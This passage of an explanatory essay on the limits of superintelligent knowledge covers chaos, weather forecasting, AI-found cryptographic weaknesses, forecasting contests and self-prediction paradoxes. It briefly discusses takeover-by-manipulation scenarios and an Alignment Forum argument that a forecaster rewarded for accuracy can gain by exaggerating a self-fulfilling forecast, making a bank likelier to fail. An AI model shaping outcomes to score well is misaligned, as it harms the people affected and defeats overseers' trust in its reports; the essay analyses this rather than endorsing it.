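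On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that a bigger belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false, and Anthropic announced its own disproof the same day. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns the satisfiability problem, in which a computer looks for a way to set n yes-or-no variables so that they meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above zero.

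Neither disproof makes any real problem easier. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Voss (2026) says in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's method is faster than trying every possibility only above 10^10000 variables. The disproofs also don't show that P equals NP, because a number of steps can grow more slowly than 2^(δn) and still grow faster than every fixed power of n.

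### Codes that rely on belief

Most Internet cryptography depends on problems that people believe are hard, so a better method for solving them can quickly have practical effects. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

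For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of finding a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimate for the largest version fell from 2^288 to 2^182. If each step used the minimum energy for erasing one bit in empty space, the old attack on the largest version would have needed more energy than 100 billion Suns contain, and the new one would need about as much as the Sun gives off in five days. That is still far more than anyone could supply, but doubling the length of the keys to restore HAWK's security would have removed much of its appeal. According to PostQuantum.com, its designers withdrew it the next day.

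Anthropic also asked Claude to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data secret. In the first runs, Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher told it to look for something new, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, though still impractical. So a widely held belief that a problem is hard can keep an AI from looking for a solution, much as it does with people.

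On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and no threat to the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

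### A barrier that AI confirmed

AI has also shown that some barriers to computation are real. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which each condition links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If every condition can be met, the puzzle is easy. You can guess one value, follow the links to find the others, and try a different value if that fails. Khot conjectured that if only 99% of the conditions can be met, even finding values that meet 1% of them can be as hard as any problem in NP.

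The conjecture has consequences for many practical problems. One is dividing guests between two tables so that as many feuding pairs as possible sit apart. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that guarantees, on average, at least 87.8% of the best possible result. If the conjecture is true and P and NP are different, no fast method can guarantee more.

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture and a version checked in Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that OpenAI's proof relies on a "completely new bizarre code" and is almost impossible to read without AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists had rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of OpenAI's proof.

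This barrier depends on the belief that P does not equal NP. If somebody proved that P equals NP and the proof gave a practical method, a computer could find the best seating plan quickly. The existing proof shows only that a superintelligence couldn't reliably beat 87.8% with a fast method unless it could also solve every other NP problem fast.

### The search for a contradiction

The sixth test question was whether a program that searches for a contradiction in standard set theory ever stops. The 215-state machine is one such program. If set theory does contain a contradiction, a superintelligence might find it and would then know that the program stops. Running the program would be a hopeless way to look, because even with the energy of the whole Sun, a program that tried every text in order of length would get through texts of only about 29 characters. The superintelligence would do better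 to look where a contradiction seemed likely, as Russell did with Frege's work.

If set theory is consistent, the program never stops, but set theory can't prove this without additional axioms. Some axioms stating that certain extremely large infinite sets exist would be enough, because they imply that standard set theory is consistent. However, if set theory contains a contradiction, so does any theory that adds axioms to it. A program that searched a stronger theory of this kind for a contradiction would raise the same question, and BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine that runs such a search for one of these theories.

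Still, mathematicians have used set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that there isn't one. A superintelligence could search much further and might understand better why there is none. It could then be almost certain that the program never stops, and if it was right, it could fairly be said to know this. But any proof it gave would have to use at least one assumption that set theory can't prove.

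## Unpredictable futures and lost pasts

To calculate the future, Laplace's intelligence needed the laws of nature, the complete present state of the universe and enough computing power. Some forecasts involve very simple laws and little computing but still fail because nobody can measure the present precisely enough.

### How an error grows in pinball

AI Impacts works this out for a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius, R, of 2 centimetres, and the gap between disks, L, is 5 centimetres. Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart:

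1. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where it faces in slightly different directions. The angle between those directions is at least d/R.
2. Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived. This doubles the difference, so their paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2dL/R apart.

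With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the distance between the balls by at least five. An error of 10^−10 metres, about the size of an atom, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the middle while the other missed it.

The same reasoning gives a rule for any chaotic system. If errors grow by a factor g at each step, then:

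number of steps you can forecast = log(largest error you can accept ÷ error at the start) / log g

Each extra step therefore requires g times as much precision at the start. In pinball, a camera 1,000 times as precise would let a player predict only about four more bounces. More computing power wouldn't add any, because the geometry is already easy to calculate.

### Quantum chance

Quantum mechanics limits how good the camera can get. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more definite an object's position is, the less definite its speed is. AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because nobody can place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That seems too strict, since the principle matters less for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, it allows an error as small as about 10^−17 metres, which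 is ten million times smaller than the width of an atom. Even so, the extra precision adds only about ten bounces.

After that, quantum mechanics gives only probabilities. AI Impacts explains that the range of places the ball might be grows at the same rate as an ordinary error, until the ball could be found almost anywhere on the table.

Some events depend directly on quantum chance. An atom of carbon-14 has an even chance of decaying within about 5,700 years, and no known measurement can show whether it will decay tomorrow. Physicists disagree about why. Many think the outcome is random. Others think every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe, and that nobody can work out which branch they will find themselves in. In a theory David Bohm published in 1952, hidden facts settle the outcome, but the theory implies that nobody can learn those facts well enough to beat the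 probabilities. On all three views, a superintelligence with perfect instruments could still give only the same odds.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which suggested that forecasts would become useless after about two weeks. Three years later the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason why better measurements might never extend this limit very far. Errors spread from small weather features to larger ones, from a gust to a thundercloud to a storm, and they spread faster from smaller features.

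This makes the atmosphere harder to forecast than pinball, where measuring five times more precisely always lets you predict one more bounce. Suppose measuring every feature over 1,000 kilometres wide gives a five-day forecast. In the simplest theory of turbulence, each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest feature they measure, they gain only 63% as much time as in the step before. The total is 5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 days and so on, which never exceeds 13.5 days, however small the features they measure.

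Later studies estimated a somewhat longer limit. One found that forecasts for the middle latitudes would stay useful for about 15 days if today's starting errors were ten times smaller. Detailed simulations suggested about 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that the limit is much longer. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to make two forecasts for every day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions slightly, ran the forecast again, and repeated this many times. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and all 732 forecasts improved. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, which they tuned over 32 days, stayed useful for 27.5 days and retained some skill until day 33.

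Vonich and Hakim had to know the following month's weather to find these starting conditions. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to find such conditions in advance. But they argue that if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions would have worked for a month.

Some of the tuning probably corrected GraphCast's mistakes rather than errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned starting conditions to Huawei's Pangu-Weather model, the error in its four-day forecasts fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

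A more serious criticism is that AI weather models leave out the process thought to cause the limit. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, which record only fairly large features at intervals of hours.

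They tested the idea on Pangu-Weather, which has four versions that forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. In the 24-hour version, tiny errors grow slowly and forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, tiny errors grow fast, much as they do in a physics-based simulation, and forecasts are useful for only two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser models learn how gusts and clouds affect large weather systems on average, without picking up the errors that come from trying to follow each one.

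Leaving out the butterfly effect improves GraphCast's forecasts, but it also makes the model a poor tool for testing whether the two-week limit exists. The best reply is that the forecasts from tuned starting conditions matched the real weather, not just another run of the model. The dispute will probably continue until somebody finds such starting conditions without looking at the outcome first.

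Predictions about the limits of forecasting have been badly wrong before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10^30 years of records, but today's AI models do it with about 40 years.

### Three black holes

Gravity can produce chaos with only three objects. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) simulated three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another until one escapes and the other two stay together. They ran each simulation to that point and then backward. Newton's laws work equally well forward and backward in time, so the masses should return to where they began. If they don't, rounding errors have grown large enough to change the result.

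They tried 1,212 starting positions. At about the precision computers normally use, roughly half of the simulations failed to return. Each extra digit of precision reduced the share of failures by only about 6.5%.

They then applied this pattern to three black holes, each a million times as heavy as the Sun and about three light-years from the others. That distance is about 10^51 times the Planck length, the scale below which physicists suspect that distance has no clear meaning. Even if somebody knew the positions to within one Planck length, up to 5% of such systems would remain unpredictable. This figure applies only to systems that start with no overall rotation, and other starting conditions might give a different one.

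The other 95% would be predictable, at least with positions that precise. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) found that predictable regions exist inside the chaotic ones at every scale, even below the Planck length. If a system starts in one of these regions, a tiny error doesn't change the outcome.

Chaos can also be slow enough not to matter for most purposes. Boekholt and colleagues estimate that small errors in predicting the solar system grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 5 million years. At that rate, an error of one metre in a planet's position would take 100 million years to grow to about 485,000 kilometres, a little more than the distance to the Moon.

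### What chaos means for a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits how well anyone can perform a task that requires forecasting a chaotic system. As a superintelligence approaches that limit, further gains in intelligence improve its performance less and less.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the argument to people. Brain cells can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically grow within a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching it almost at once, so a superintelligence couldn't reliably manipulate someone by testing sentences on a simulation of them. The page also dismisses stories in which a machine takes over the world by making one odd remark that sets off a long chain of events it has foreseen.

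Critics reply that the same argument would rule out things people have already done. People face the same chaos, yet they have reached the Moon and survived in Antarctica by adjusting as they went. A superintelligence could do the same with better instruments and faster reactions.

A superintelligence could also avoid chaotic situations. AI Impacts points out that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, rather than trying to predict a long series of bounces. A very fast vibration can even hold a pendulum with its weight above the pivot, where the slightest touch would normally topple it.

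In some ways chaos makes steering easier, because a small push can have a large effect. NASA engineers used small, well-timed burns and five passes of the Moon to send ISEE-3, an old spacecraft with little fuel left, past a comet in 1985. But they had to keep tracking the spacecraft and correcting its path, which isn't possible when a signal takes thousands of years to arrive. Steering is also harder when someone else is trying to steer in the opposite direction.

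Averages often stay predictable too. A casino can predict the year's takings quite well even though it can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel. When Boekholt and colleagues compared their least and most precise simulations, individual systems often broke up at very different times, but the overall spread of times was about the same. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple cases, but warn that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably.

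The critics make a good case that a superintelligence could achieve most of its goals despite chaos. But it still wouldn't be omniscient, because it could avoid chaotic situations without knowing how they would have turned out.

### Rain in London a year from today

The seventh test question was whether it will rain in London a year from today. In an average December, London has about 11 days with at least a millimetre of rain, so the chance for any given date that month is about 35%. A superintelligence might improve on this slightly by studying conditions that change slowly, such as ocean temperatures. It couldn't do much better until about two weeks before the date, or perhaps a month if Vonich and Hakim are right.

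Quantum effects in a single cloud are tiny, but a year is probably more than enough time for them to change the weather in London. If quantum events are random, there may be no fact yet about what London's weather will be a year from now.

The system could try to make it rain by seeding clouds. AI Impacts notes that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their actions every day, as new errors grew. A system that succeeded would know in advance that it would rain, but only because it had chosen to make it rain.

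### Predicting how people's lives will go

There may also be a low limit on how accurately human lives can be predicted, because they depend on chance meetings, illnesses and other people's decisions. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used the Fragile Families study, which had followed more than 4,000 American children from birth and collected almost 13,000 pieces of information about each family. They gave 160 teams the data up to age nine, along with some of the results at age 15, and asked them to predict the rest, including the children's school grades and whether their families had been evicted.

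On a scale where perfect predictions score 1 and guessing the average for everyone scores 0, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than with guessing the average. A simple formula using four pieces of information did almost as well as the best entries.

This shows how little researchers could predict from the survey, but is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and a survey can easily miss a helpful neighbour or a bad teacher. Some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that lives would often be hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

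### AI against the best human forecasters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and that people are already close to the best possible accuracy. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best anyone can do is forecast a 70% chance of heads.

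The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the people won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

| Season | AI team's score against the human team |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
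| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in April 2025, human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI systems. By this summer, the gap was small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The four best individual forecasters were still people, but AI systems took four of the top ten places, up from one in the spring.

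A second comparison, ForecastBench, uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The company Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

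Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and the forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. An AI system could do well on these questions just by copying the price.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because no AI system is clearly ahead of the best human forecasters. But AI systems improved very quickly until they matched them, and we can't tell from a single summer's scores whether they will stop there. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought a year ago that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that they are now close.

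The writer Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives his reasoning and the case against it. In a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote, prediction markets beat simple formulas by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings, which might mean there was little left to predict. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and other rules to keep matches close.

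Even so, he estimates that the possible gain is modest. He calculates that if a market gives an event a 50% chance and the event then happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. These numbers rest on loose comparisons, including one with chess, but they suggest that a system could forecast far better than any person and still be unsure about most of what people bet on.

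### Why the past fades

Laplace's intelligence would know the past as well as the future, but the past can be harder to work out for anyone who has to rely on measurements. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one AI model to predict the next day's weather and another of the same design to work out the previous day's. Running each model repeatedly gave useful forecasts for 9.1 days ahead, but useful reconstructions for only 6.5 days back. An ordinary physics simulation breaks down quickly when run backward.

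The reason is that friction and the flow of heat smooth out differences. Suppose a cup of tea starts 60 degrees warmer than the room, and the difference halves every 20 minutes. After ten hours, the difference is less than a ten-millionth of a degree. To tell whether the tea started 60 or 50 degrees warmer, you would have to measure its temperature to within about a hundred-millionth of a degree. The precision you need doubles every 20 minutes, much as it grows with each bounce in pinball.

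Most physicists think the information still exists somewhere. Some of it is in the movements of air molecules, and some has left the Earth as heat radiation, which nobody can catch because it travels at the speed of light. A superintelligence could therefore find out about a past event only if enough traces of it were still within reach.

### Secrets that people had nearly given up on

Sometimes the traces are better than anyone realised. Several American cryptography standards use "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied, without explanation, for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. An employee recalled that they came from a joke phrase, and people spent years trying to guess it.

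In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had found the real source of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, which makes a hidden weakness much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result.

A number from such a generator may look random, but it depends on when the generator started. If the clock counts in seconds, a year has only about 32 million possible starting times, and a computer can easily try them all. Once somebody had thought of the right generator, the seeds alone were enough to confirm the answer.

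AI has also helped people read old secret messages. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had helped crack most of the list since mid-September.

In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed why so many old ciphers are breakable. If a cipher replaces each letter with another, there are about 4 × 10^26 ways to do it, and identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information. Ordinary English is so repetitive that each letter of the coded message provides about 3.2 of those bits. A message of about 28 letters is usually enough, because only one decoding will produce sensible English.

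### Messages that nobody can recover

Shannon also proved that one kind of cipher, the one-time pad, is unbreakable. The sender shifts each letter of the message along the alphabet by a random amount. The list of shifts, called the key, is as long as the message, and the sender and receiver use it once and then destroy it. If a spy intercepts the letters XQKVT, one key turns them into LUNCH, another turns them into DEATH, and there is a key for every other five-letter word. All the keys are equally likely, so the intercepted letters reveal only the length of the message.

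Soviet spies used one-time pads in the 1940s. American codebreakers read all or part of about 3,000 of their messages, but only because the Soviet manufacturer had printed some pages of the pads twice. A superintelligence might find more repeated pages. For a message whose key was truly random and used only once, it would need another source, such as a draft in an archive or a report of what the receiver did next.

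Evidence about the whole universe can disappear too. In *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (2007), Lawrence Krauss and Robert Scherrer considered what astronomers would see about 100 billion years or more from now. The expansion of the universe will have carried all distant galaxies out of sight. The afterglow of the Big Bang will be extremely faint, and eventually the thin gas in our galaxy will block it. Stars will have made so much helium that nobody will be able to work out how much there was at first. Astronomers who evolved then would probably conclude that they lived in a single galaxy surrounded by empty, unchanging space.

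The astronomer Avi Loeb suggested in 2011 that future astronomers might still find a clue to the Big Bang by tracking stars thrown out of the galaxy as the expansion of the universe carries them away. A system that began collecting records today would not need to rediscover the Big Bang, as long as it kept its records safe for 100 billion years.

### What a lost play said

The eighth test question was what a lost play said. Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, but only seven survive complete. For many of the others, scholars have the titles, the myths they were based on and a few lines that later writers quoted. A superintelligence could search every library for more quotations and work out the likely plot better than any scholar.

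It could also write a play just like one by Sophocles. But a Greek tragedy has roughly 8,000 words, or about 32,000 bits at 4 bits a word. If the system's knowledge of his style, the myth and the surviving quotations supplied three quarters of those bits, the remaining 8,000 would still leave 2^8000 possible versions, with no evidence of which one the actors performed.

The performance itself left traces, but they are out of reach. The sound of the actors' voices turned into a little heat within seconds. The sunlight that reflected off the actors is now more than 2,400 light-years away.

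The best hope of recovering a lost text is that a copy survives. In 1907 archaeologists digging at an ancient rubbish dump in Egypt found a papyrus with about 400 lines of *The Trackers*, a lost play by Sophocles. Since 2023 researchers have used machine learning to read scrolls that Vesuvius burned in the year 79, without unrolling them. A superintelligence could read many more such scrolls and suggest where to dig. If no copy is left, it could describe the plot and recite the quoted lines, but it couldn't recover the rest of the play.

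## Questions about itself, questions of value and questions nobody asks

A superintelligence can't know the text of a lost play because no copy survives. But even a machine that held every record ever made and could compute anything would get some questions wrong, because those questions are partly about the answer it will give.

### Asking a machine whether it will say no

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that no device inside a universe can correctly answer every question about that universe, whatever its laws of physics. He defines a device as anything that people can set up in different ways and that ends by giving a yes or a no, such as a computer that makes forecasts, or a telescope together with the astronomer who reads it. He counts a device as able to answer a question if some way of setting it up guarantees the right answer.

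The proof depends on asking the device, "Will your answer be 'no'?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer wasn't "no". If it answers "no", it is also wrong because its answer was "no".

A question about the outside world can also be impossible for the machine to answer correctly. Suppose a lamp on its roof flashes at noon if the machine answers "yes" and stays dark if it answers "no". A day later, the light from any flash will be one light-day away. Just before noon, somebody asks the machine whether that distant region will be free of the lamp's light at noon tomorrow. If it answers "yes", the lamp flashes and the light reaches the region by then, so the answer is wrong. "No" is also wrong, because the lamp stays dark and the region will be free of its light. Wolpert shows that some question of this kind exists for any computer predicting a universe without chance, because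 the answer it displays today affects the state of the universe tomorrow.

The theorem doesn't depend on chaos, quantum chance or the speed of light. It would apply even to an imaginary machine that could solve Turing's halting problem. Laplace's intelligence would fail in the same way if it were part of the universe it was predicting.

### Two machines that predict each other

Another device may be able to answer the question that this one can't, since Wolpert proves that for any single question about the universe, some possible device can answer it. But if people can set up two devices independently, the devices can't both reliably predict each other's answers. If they could, one person could set device A to give the same answer as B while another set B to give the opposite answer to A, and the answers can't both match and differ.

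Wolpert also says that one device "strongly infers" another if it can put the second device into any setup and correctly predict the answer the second will then give. The first device can then emulate the second completely, much as a general-purpose computer can run any program written for a simpler one.

No two devices can strongly infer each other. Suppose devices A and B could. One of B's setups would make B give the opposite answer to A, and A could put B into that setup while also matching B's answer, which is a contradiction. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others, a result Wolpert jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem". He adds that a physical device of this kind would need infinitely many possible setups. This rules out any finite computer, even one made from a galaxy. The device could also strongly infer all the others only for a moment,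 because the same machine a minute later counts as another device.

### How often the trap matters

Wolpert himself says that these limits are often irrelevant, because people seldom need a device that can answer every possible question. A machine's answer about dark matter doesn't change what dark matter is made of, but its forecast of the wage a worker would accept tomorrow could change that wage, because a worker who hears the forecast may hold out for more.

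A machine could also stay silent when asked whether its answer will be "no". It would then know that it hadn't answered "no", but if it said so, it would be answering "no" and would be wrong.

Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a superintelligence that has to predict whether a red lamp or a blue one will light up at noon. It knows exactly how the lamps work, has unlimited computing power and lives in a universe without chance. If it expects blue, it must press a button by 11:59, and if it expects red, it must leave the button alone. A circuit that almost anyone could build detects whether the button has been pressed and lights the lamp the superintelligence didn't predict, so the prediction is bound to be wrong.

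Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, explain why more knowledge wouldn't help. Suppose the machine leaves the button alone whenever it can't find a correct forecast. It then knows that the blue lamp will light, but if it pressed the button to say so, the red lamp would light instead. Calculating faster wouldn't help either, as long as the circuit has time to react after the forecast.

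Here the machine cannot announce a correct forecast, but it could still write "blue" on a piece of paper and seal it in an envelope. A circuit that read the machine's memory as well as the button would remove that option too, which is the case Wolpert's theorem covers.

### Forecasts that people hear

People react to forecasts too, though seldom as consistently as the circuit. If polls indicate that nearly everyone will vote, some people will decide that their own vote isn't needed. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) argued that a public forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for people's reaction to it.

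Suppose that turnout responds to a published forecast, *p*, like this:

turnout = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

If the forecaster announces a turnout of 80%, only 50% of people vote, and if the forecaster announces 50%, 65% vote. To be right, the forecast *p* has to equal the turnout it produces, which is 0.9 − 0.5*p*, so the forecaster has to announce 60%.

Such a forecast exists whenever turnout changes smoothly with the forecast. A forecast of 0% can't be too high, and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. Somewhere between, the forecast must change from too low to too high, and at that point it is exactly right. The forecaster still has to find out how people react, perhaps by comparing earlier elections.

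The argument fails if people's reaction to the forecast jumps suddenly. Suppose 70% of people vote when the turnout forecast is below 65%, and only 50% vote when it is 65% or more. Then no forecast is right. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), the economist J. S. Jordan studied a model of trade under uncertainty and found that it too may have no correct public forecast unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow range of data.

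*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, reaches a more optimistic result. It proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, however the forecasts affect them. This accuracy is statistical, which is easier to achieve than being right every time. In the example with the jump, a forecaster could announce just under 65% at three elections out of four and exactly 65% at the fourth. Average turnout would then be 65%, in line with the forecasts, although each forecast would miss by about 5 or 15 points.

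Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if people believed it. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they expect it to survive, it may well survive. A machine that people trusted could make either forecast correct by announcing it, so asking it what will happen would amount to asking it to choose the outcome.

Rewarding a machine for accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will be honest when its forecast can affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines the usual ways of scoring forecasts, under which a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes if the forecast can't affect the outcome. If it can, the forecaster can also gain by making the outcome easier to predict.

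For example, suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if the machine forecasts 0%, and the chance rises by half a percentage point for each point added to the forecast. A forecast of 60% is honest, because it makes the true chance 60%. Suppose also that the machine's penalty is the square of its error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The honest forecast has an average penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the true chance to 80% but has an average penalty of 0.20. The machine therefore scores better by exaggerating, which makes the bank more likely to fail.

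### Knowing today what you will learn tomorrow

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor can fully foresee its own future, including what it will come to know. Rummens and Cuypers divide his case into three arguments, two of which are about capacity. A machine that tried to describe everything it was doing would also have to describe its own describing, and it can't hold enough information about itself to make an accurate forecast. A memory inside a galaxy can't record the galaxy's complete state for much the same reason.

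Popper's other argument relies on Gödel's theorem. He suggested that a machine can't predict whether it will later be able to answer the mathematical question of whether the information it then holds is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that somebody could build a machine that responds to all mathematical questions with a perfectly predictable error message. Popper's former student Joseph Agassi, in *Versions of Determinism*, also judges the proof inconclusive.

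Popper later gave a simpler argument, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out. The growth of knowledge affects the course of history. But "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because if we could, we would already know it today. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The middle step is true almost by definition, but it rules out less than Popper wanted. A doctor who orders a blood test can't say today what the result will be, but she knows she will have it on Thursday, and she may know what she will do in either case. A machine could predict when it would finish a proof, or which of two theories would survive an experiment, without knowing every detail of the result. It couldn't predict a new idea in full, because writing out the prediction would mean having the idea.

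### What the system will decide tomorrow

The ninth test question was what the system itself will decide tomorrow. The system could answer this for many ordinary decisions. If it checks its disks every morning, it can safely say it will decide to check them tomorrow. It can also make a decision today and stick to it, in which case its answer is a plan rather than a forecast.

A machine may be unable to predict its own hard decisions. Takács argues that self-prediction is the decisive case, and that Rummens and Cuypers didn't take it seriously enough. A sealed envelope can't hide a prediction from the machine that made it. A machine built to do the opposite of whatever it expected to do could never correctly predict its own choice. Few engineers would build such a machine, but a poker-playing system might have a good reason to abandon any move it found predictable.

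Even a cooperative machine would have trouble predicting its own decision if the decision required a lot of thought. To predict tomorrow's decision, it would usually have to weigh the same considerations today, which would mean making the decision a day early. If the decision depended on a message due in the morning, the machine could only list what it would do in response to each likely message.

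Another system might predict the machine's decision better if it had a copy of the machine, could guess the message and kept its forecast secret. But that system would have the same problem predicting its own decisions. The machine can therefore know many of its future decisions in advance, but it will learn some only by making them.

### Truths that nobody could know

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that if some truth is never known, then some truth can't be known. Suppose Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his tenth birthday, and nobody ever finds this out. Then this statement is true: "Caesar had an even number of hairs that day, and nobody ever knows that he did." But nobody could know the whole statement, because they would have to know its first half, and if anyone knew the first half, the second half would be false.

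Fitch's proof refutes the claim that a machine could find out any truth it was asked about, even if it never got round to them all. It doesn't refute omniscience, which is a stronger claim, because the proof starts from an unknown truth and a being that knew every truth would leave none. One of the main replies, from the philosopher Neil Tennant, is to make an exception for statements that nobody could know without contradiction. This fits what people want from a knowledgeable machine, though it may seem too convenient. They would ask whether the number of hairs was even. The evidence for that is gone, which is a separate problem, but nothing in Fitch's proof stops a machine from finding it out.

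Patrick Grim argued against omniscience on the grounds that there is no set of all truths. Alvin Plantinga replied that a being could know every truth even without such a set. Grim then rebuilt the argument without sets and concluded that nobody can coherently talk about all truths. In their exchange, published in 1993, Plantinga answered that this conclusion is itself a claim about all truths, so Grim can't state it if he is right. This reply is strong, but it doesn't show where Grim's reasoning goes wrong. The dispute matters little for a machine either way, because the truths that cause the trouble are about endless collections of other truths, and hardly anyone would ask about them.

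### How to divide a health budget

The tenth test question was how a government should divide a fixed health budget. Much of this question is factual. A superintelligence could work out what each treatment would do, who it would help and what it would cost, and it might find savings that made some hard choices unnecessary.

Suppose the superintelligence has done all this and £10 million remains. The money could treat 1,000 people with a mild illness, who would each gain the equivalent of two months of healthy life, or save 10 people from a fatal illness, who would each gain 12 years. Treating the mild illness would add about 167 years in total, and treating the fatal one would add 120. Someone who wants the most healthy life for the money will choose the 1,000, and someone who gives priority to the worst off will probably choose the 10. They agree on every number, so more measurements won't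 settle their disagreement.

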